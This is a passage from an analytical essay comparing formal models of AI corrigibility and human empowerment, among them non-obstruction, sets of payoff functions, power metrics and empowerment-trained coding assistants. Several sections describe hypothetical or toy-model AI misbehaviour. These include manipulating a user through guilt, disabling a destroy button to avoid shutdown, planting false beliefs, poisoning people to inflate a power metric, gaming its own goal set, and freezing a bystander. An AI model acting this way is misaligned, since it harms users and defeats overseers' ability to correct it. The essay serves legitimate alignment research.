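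The last row of the table is Turner's most ambitious claim, that the benefits of corrigibility reduce to a weak kind of alignment with many possible goals. Turner's argument explicitly relies on the simplified setting. If people have an actual payoff function, Turner argues, it doesn't matter whether the AI literally lets us correct it, as long as switching it on doesn't hamper our goals. That is persuasive if what we want is already settled and correction is only a way of getting it, but much less so if people partly work out what they want by trying things, objecting and changing course. An AI can't be aligned in advance with the result of a process that hasn't happened yet, so a person may have good reason to keep the ability to correct it, even if losing that ability wouldn't hamper any of the goals currently being considered.

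A weaker version survives. Corrigibility may often be a good way to avoid setting back any goal in S, and that could be one of its main benefits, though not necessarily the only one. Turner suggested that if payoff functions can't represent our goals, we might have to rely on the AI's intentions instead of its effects.

### A person with several payoff functions

So far we have only taken the payoff function away. For one kind of departure from the model, incomplete preferences, there is a precise replacement. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern hinted at it in 1944, when they remarked that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked it out with a set of payoff functions, U. A person finds lottery p at least as good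 as lottery q if and only if

E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

One option therefore beats another only if no function in the set ranks it lower. Dubra and colleagues prove that transitive preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy independence and a slightly stronger version of continuity. The theorem covers any game with finitely many endings.

It fits Maya's choice of job very well. Give her one payoff function for her career and another for village life:

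| Job | Career | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 8 | 3 |
| School | 4 | 7 |
| School with an extra $100 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

The improved school job beats the original on both counts. Neither school job beats the office job on both counts, and the office job doesn't beat either of them on both. These are the three attitudes that no single payoff function could represent.

If we add the two columns together to get a single function, the office and the school score 11 each, and the improved school scores 11.2. The sum preserves the one preference Maya has, but it also implies that she is indifferent between the office and the school and that she prefers the improved school to the office, neither of which is true. Economists call a single function of this kind an Aumann utility. According to a 2002 manuscript of the paper, we can't recover the person's preferences from it, because it contains less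 information than they do. The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The manuscript's uniqueness theorem implies that we can multiply the career column by 10 and leave the village column alone without changing Maya's preferences, but the office's total would then be much higher than that of either version of the school.

Turner's comparison of "on" and "off" gives each payoff function its own policy. One imaginary Maya cares only about her career, another only about the village, and each acts accordingly. We can redo the comparison with the real Maya, who follows one policy, and score the result with both payoff functions. Suppose that, with no AI running, both jobs are available and she happens to take the office job. One AI would improve the ferry, which raises both of the office job's payoffs (to 9 and 4), but would also lead to the school closing. Another would leave both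 jobs as they are and persuade her to take the school job.

| | Her one policy: career | Her one policy: village | Separate policies: career | Separate policies: village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Ferry improves, school closes | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| AI talks her into the school | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The two methods disagree about both AIs. The ferry AI is an improvement if we use Maya's one policy, but obstructive if we use separate policies, because someone devoted to the village would have taken the school job and now can't. Turner's method protects an option that the real Maya was not going to use. Whether that is good depends on how much we value unused options.

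The persuasive AI is the more worrying case. It passes Turner's test with no loss, because the two single-minded Mayas know what they want and ignore the AI. The real Maya has no preference to hold on to, and ends up in a different job. This isn't worse by her own preferences, because one payoff has risen and the other has fallen. But the test covers only people with definite goals, so it misses the AI's influence on her.

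With a set of payoff functions, "not worse" is also weaker than "at least as good". We could require that every payoff stays level or rises, which would rule out any AI that moves Maya from one of these jobs to the other. Or we could use a more permissive rule and object only when some payoff has fallen and none has risen, but an AI could get around that rule in small steps. After talking her into the school, it could talk her into returning to the office on slightly worse terms, worth 7.9 and 2.9. Neither move is a loss by the permissive rule, yet she finishes below her original 8 and 3 on both payoffs. We therefore have to compare each new job with where she started as well as with her latest job.

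The same choice arises with shutdown. Carey and Everitt's vigilant person uses one utility function to judge whether letting the AI continue looks worse than shutting it down. If continuing would be worth −3 for Maya's career and +2 for her village life, and shutdown 0 for both, she could reasonably wait to shut the AI down until both values are negative, or do so as soon as either is. Only the second rule makes her vigilant for each payoff function separately, which Carey and Everitt's theorem would need to protect both. But under that rule she would also switch off an AI that greatly helped her career and only slightly harmed her village life.

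Sets of payoff functions can help with the representation assumption too. Being a good parent might have one payoff function for keeping a child safe and another for letting them become independent. There is still only one policy, the one this parent would follow in trying to be a good parent. Write G for a goal like this and U(G) for its set of payoff functions. Non-obstruction then becomes the condition that

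E[u | on, pol(G)] ≥ E[u | off, pol(G)] for every G in S and every u in U(G).

So when goals have gaps, non-obstruction gives a clear verdict less often, but it doesn't become incoherent, as Turner feared it might. But the theorem keeps the independence axiom, so it doesn't cover people who choose as Allais did, and it can't reconcile Tom's choices between bets with the prices he puts on them.

### When the AI changes the goal

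All of these comparisons hold the goal fixed while the AI acts, but an AI that talks to people will sometimes change what they want. Suppose Maya's goal is office time, worth 8.4 to her with the AI off, and her father, who lives nearby, is lonely during the day. One assistant tells her he is lonely. She thinks it over, comes to care more about keeping him company than about the office, and starts working from home. Another assistant plays on her guilt every morning until she does the same.

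Whether the model classifies the two assistants as obstructive depends on what pol(P) means when somebody stops wanting P. If it describes what a person who starts out with P would do, then Maya gives up on the office in both cases, her payoff for office time falls from 8.4 to 0, and both assistants are obstructive. If it describes a person who pursues P to the end, she keeps taking the ferry, her payoff does not fall, and neither assistant is obstructive. On either reading, the model treats honest persuasion and manipulation alike.

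Judging the assistants by her new goal doesn't help, since both have made her want what she now has. That standard would also favour the AI that reshaped Nina to pursue an easy goal. Requiring that she do no worse by either her old goal or her new one would forbid most changes of mind, including ones people are later glad of.

Varying the facts instead of the goal is a promising way to tell the two assistants apart. If Maya's father were happy, the honest assistant would say nothing, while the manipulative one would still keep her at home. Suppose he is lonely with a probability of 20%, and Maya's goal is to be with him when he is lonely and at the office when he isn't, with a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With no assistant, she always goes to the office and is right 80% of the time. The honest assistant raises this to 100%, and the manipulative one lowers it to 20% by keeping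 her at home every day. The honest assistant now passes, and the manipulative one counts as obstructive.

This works because we have redescribed Maya's change of heart as learning. She had always wanted to be where she was needed, but had been wrong about where that was. Many changes of mind are like this, and Turner's model can handle them if S includes the deeper goal. But someone who takes up gardening and slowly comes to love it may not have been wrong about anything before. In that case, no fact about her old goals made gardening the right choice, so we can't tell a good influence from a bad one by checking whether it tracked such a fact.

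Turner noted Stuart Armstrong's observation that the strongest protection against manipulation requires an AI to know or learn human values, and thought the frame explained why. To avoid setting back a person's true goal, an AI has to know which kinds of persuasion serve that goal. If the person has no true goal, the AI can't learn this, and the standard for good persuasion has to come from somewhere else. Carey and Everitt describe corrigibility as following a person's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". An AI that accepts every correction could still have talked the person into the correction, and payoff functions alone aren't enough to determine when that was inappropriate.

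## What can replace the payoff function in the model?

In Turner's model, a payoff function defines a goal and supplies the numbers for comparing "on" with "off". Other models use something weaker for one or both of these purposes, often because their designers doubt that an AI could ever learn a person's payoffs. The simplest of these models don't include goals.

### Measuring how far a person can change the AI

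In the summer of 2020, a few months before proposing non-obstruction, Turner drafted a measure of corrigibility that mentions no goals. It applies to a game in which actions can change the players' policies as well as the world. Typing a new program into a terminal, for instance, might replace the AI's policy. Fixed rules of the environment determine which actions have such effects, and neither player has to maximise anything. For an AI that starts in state s, the measure is

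max over p of I(π_H now; π_AI at time n | s, π_AI now).

Here π_H is the person's policy, π_AI is the AI's, and I is mutual information, measured in bits. The person's policy is drawn from p, a probability distribution over the policies they are mentally capable of following, and we use the p that gives the largest I. If the person can follow four policies and each always leads to a different AI policy, the measure is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI ends up with the same policy whichever one the person follows, the measure is 0.

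In Turner's example, a person and an AI decide whether a room's walls will be red or blue. The person can paint, or use a terminal to give the AI a new policy. The AI can choose not to interfere, switch off the terminal, force a colour, try to persuade the person, or manipulate them with some chance of success. If it switches off the terminal at once or always forces a colour, the measure is 0. Suppose instead that the terminal offers two new policies and the person has to pick one. The measure is then 1 bit if the AI leaves the terminal alone, and half a bit if its manipulation works half the time and blocks the new policy whenever it works.

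Persuasion doesn't count against the AI on this measure, because Turner presumes that people could ignore it if they tried. This resembles the effort reading of pol, but the measure doesn't need pol, because it uses only a list of policies the person could follow, not which one they would follow for each goal.

Turner admitted that the measure has serious failures. An AI that always adopts the opposite of the policy the person typed still gets the full 1 bit. So does an AI that kills the person just before adopting the policy they asked for. If the terminal also lets people choose among 1,000 colours for the AI's status light, the measure rises by about 10 bits, though nobody gains control over anything important. Turner thought the measure was interesting but definitely unsafe for a smart AI to optimise.

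### Influence without goals

Turner's measure adapts empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow.

Recent assistants maximise effective empowerment, which is easier to compute than empowerment because it uses the actions the person takes instead of searching for the most informative ones. The difference matters for people with settled habits. In the pancake game, someone who could have any of the three endings but always picks pancakes has log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment.

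Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how influence relates to getting what one wants:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment.

G is the goal the person is pursuing, A their actions and ξ the whole course of events. I(G; ξ), called goal revelation, is how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. I(A → ξ) is the information that the person's actual actions carry into events. B is a lower bound that rises with the person's ability to attain their possible goals.

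People who can attain their goals must have some influence, but people with influence may attain nothing, even if events reveal their goals. For example, if a shop assistant always sells customers the colour they like least, their preferences determine which colour they get, but they never get the one they want. An AI that maximises empowerment can go wrong in another way, by replacing a person's choice of breakfast with a choice of 1,000 light colours.

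Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random one-step environments that excluded both failures. Even there, their measures of attainment, revelation and empowerment agreed on the best state only about half the time. An AI meant to help people get what they want therefore needs some representation of what they might want.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025) reintroduce goals without assuming that a person has any particular one. The AI they propose never guesses a person's actual goal, but it needs a model of what each person would do for each possible goal, which is the same kind of object as pol. They published the proposal as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in August 2026 as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

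A goal is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching any state in the set. "In the office by nine" is a goal. Office time comes in degrees, so we would have to replace it with several all-or-nothing goals, such as "arrive early" and "arrive on time or earlier".

The first step is to measure how well the person can attain a goal g from the current state s. Call this C_g(s). It equals 1 if s is already in g, and 0 if the game has ended anywhere else. Otherwise

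C_g(s) = γ × the expected value of C_g at the next state,

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes slow success count for less. If we ignore the discount, C_g is simply the probability that the person reaches g by following pol(g). It is Turner's attainable utility with every payoff restricted to 0 or 1.

The second step combines all the goals into one number, the person's power:

power = log₂ (sum over all goals of C_g^ζ).

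*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives this form from a list of conditions. Power must not depend on how we label the goals, and one goal's contribution must not depend on the others, so we add up a separate term for each goal. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, so each term is C_g raised to an exponent ζ. This exponent must exceed 1 for reliable control to count more than unreliable control. Because of the logarithm, power over two unrelated matters together is the sum of the power over each.

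Here are four situations with ζ = 2:

| Situation | Chance of reaching each goal | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two certain outcomes | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two coin tosses, covering four outcomes | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| One of four outcomes happens whatever the person does | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Chance alone picks one of four outcomes | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼ | −2 bits |

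In the second row, someone who wants heads on the first coin picks that coin and succeeds half the time, and the same holds for the other three outcomes. With an exponent of 1, the coin tosses would be worth 1 bit, the same as two certain options. The main argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry, since full control over four outcomes is then worth +2 bits and leaving them entirely to chance is worth −2 bits. An exponent of 2 is a reasonable convention, but someone who disliked uncertainty more could choose 3.

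We can also compute Maya's power over her commute, counting each of the four endings as a goal. She can reach "on time" with certainty, "early" with probability 0.8, and "late" and "home" with probability 0.2 each, since both require the operator to cancel. The squares of these probabilities add up to 1.72, so her power is log₂ 1.72, or about 0.78 bits. Under the new operator, she always arrives on time, and her power falls to 0.

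Probabilities run from 0 to 1 for every goal, so multiplying one goal's payoffs by 10 doesn't change the result. But giving every goal on the list equal weight creates a different problem. Suppose Maya can choose between two jobs and, separately, between two drinks. That gives her four combinations, or 2 bits. If an AI takes away the choice of job and offers eight drinks, she goes up to 3 bits. This AI would fail non-obstruction because it sets back every goal that includes the lost job.

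When there are several people, the AI adds up 2^(−power) over everyone and tries to keep the sum small. With two people who have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so no gain for the other can make up for the loss. This protects a neighbour's last choice, which Turner's one-person landscape could not do. The AI then combines the results over time and over uncertain futures. It favours actions that lead to more long-term power without strictly maximising it, because the measure almost certainly leaves out some aspect of power.

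Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several toy models. If a person follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 2 and each option leads to a different goal, two options give 0.63 bits, six give 1.09 and twenty give only 0.65, because a long menu causes more mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's AI therefore offers about six options, while an AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. Heitzig and Potham's AI also asks for confirmation. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, asking once more before acting raises C_g from 0.89 to 0.96.

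However, this objective doesn't guarantee that the AI will be easy to correct. In another toy model, the AI usually keeps its pause button working but disables its destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If it expects people to pause it too often, it disables both. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped those people attain more goals.

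### A minus sign in the wrong place

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept full payoff functions but drew them at random. On Harms's account, proposed in 2024, people have power when things go better by their values because they acted on those values. Draw two payoff functions, v and w, from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. Suppose the person's values are w. Then

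power = E[v(outcome when they act on v)] − E[v(outcome when they act on w)].

Harms's example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each other dish 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other dish 15% of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 to her on average. If her orders were based on random values, the average would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. With perfect servants, her power would be about 57. Harms intended the measure to give her no power if the servants ignored her orders and read her wishes from her face. She would always get pizza, but her orders would make no difference.

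The distribution has to be fixed in advance. If it depended on people's real values, an AI could increase their measured power by making those values more random.

About a year later, Harms found a fault in the subtracted term. For example, suppose two payoff functions are equally likely. One gives 10 to pizza and 0 to broccoli, the other gives 0 to pizza and 10 to broccoli, and both give −100 to poison. Suppose also that the AI can both see the person's values and hear the order.

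| The AI's rule | Acting on v | Acting on w | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve whatever the person orders | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Serve the order if it conflicts with the person's values, and poison if it matches them | −45 | −100 | 55 |

The poisoning AI scores higher because it makes the subtracted term very low: a person who acts on w always gives an order that matches w, and so gets poisoned. The AI loses less on the first term, because v and w differ half the time, and then it serves the order. Real people mostly order what they want, so the AI would usually poison them.

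An AI that can tell the two cases apart can spoil the subtracted term without also spoiling the first, which Harms had thought impossible. Dropping the subtracted term repairs this example, because the obedient AI then scores 10 against −45. But an AI with an unclear order might then do whatever most simple payoff functions favour, which could include gathering power for itself. Harms concluded that the formula was useful only as a cautionary tale.

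A second part of the proposal tried to prevent manipulation by penalising any difference between the values people would have with the AI acting and the values they would have if it did nothing. Unlike the random draws, this penalty requires people to have a particular payoff function, because it concerns their real values. Harms acknowledged that the penalty would also discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who might learn from it.

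### Training assistants to empower people

Empowerment has so far gone further in practice than the measures that include goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained assistants that suggest code without trying to infer what the programmer wants. Earlier experiments by Yuqing Du and others (2020) and Myers and others (2024) mostly used grid worlds and simple video games.

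The method relies on the idea that writing predictable text gives a person little influence over the final program, so the assistant should write that text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To make a training example, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and kept the longest continuation whose combined probability under a language model stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three fragments have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. The first two multiply to 0.90 and all three to 0.36, so the example stops after two.

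Another language model, Gemma 3, wrote the training programs while attempting 4,138 contest problems. Gemma also filled the programmer's role in a test on 554 new problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with the empowering assistants than with a baseline trained to continue the same programs without the rule about where to stop.

In a double-blind study, 18 people then tried the new assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions stopped after 20 fragments.

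| | Empowering assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for real use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops its suggestions at the right point. It is weaker evidence that empowerment explains this preference, because the preferred assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and the study with people had no comparison assistant with suggestions of the same length. Text can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to goals. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess even if the programmer doesn't care what it is.

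Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot trained with this objective can help without guessing the person's goal, at least where opening one door makes many goals reachable.

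The experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* add a bystander. In 400 random five-by-five grids, an assistant helped a simulated user either by maximising the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises empowerment | Infers the goal |
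|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The researchers suspect the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The empowering assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to use freezing. Knowing what one person wants can make an assistant more dangerous to other people. However, the percentages count losses of any size, and route-planning programs stood in for both humans.

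Another assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 grids where the ordinary empowering assistant had left the bystander worse off, this one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

### Who chooses the goals and the model of the person?

None of these models requires a person's one true payoff function to measure power, but each still requires other information about people.

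| Model | What represents a goal | What it needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's policy-modification measure | Nothing | The policies they could follow |
| Empowerment | Nothing | The actions they could take |
| Ellis and colleagues | Nothing | What people usually write next |
| Heitzig and Potham | A set of states | What they would do for each goal |
| Harms's measure | A randomly drawn payoff function | What they would do for each payoff function |

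When a model includes goals, somebody has to list them or choose a distribution over them. Suppose one AI offers pancakes or dogs and another offers three kinds of donut. If "donuts" is a single goal, the first AI gives the person 1 bit and the second gives 0. If each kind of donut is a separate goal, the second gives 1.58 bits, more than the first. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* recognises this problem and suggests making every state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The result then depends on how finely the AI's world model divides up donuts. An AI that helps build its own model could benefit from a convenient division. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention separate work on how an AI with such an objective can game its own set of goals.

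The model of human behaviour is just as important. Heitzig and Potham assume a mixture of habit and a Boltzmann policy. Their simulated person also expects the AI to take the worst action that it hasn't promised to avoid. They say they chose this assumption to encourage the AI to make promises, not for realism. That may be sensible engineering, but it means part of pol doesn't describe the person.

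Errors in the rest of the model can be harmful. If the AI thinks that someone with β = 2 has β = 4, it will offer about 54 options instead of six. The person's power is then about −0.3 bits, less than if they had no choice. Dropping the payoff function therefore doesn't answer Collman's worry about people who pursue their goals badly. It may make that worry more serious, because the AI now uses its model of human error to decide how many choices people get.

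One compromise is to weight each goal by the probability that the person holds it, and to update the weights as the AI observes the person's behaviour. Maya's choice of job could then count for more than her choice of drink. But the AI would have to infer the weights from her behaviour, which again requires assumptions about how she turns goals into actions. If she has no settled goal, the weights could at most describe which goals she is likely to take up, and the AI's own behaviour may influence which ones she takes up.
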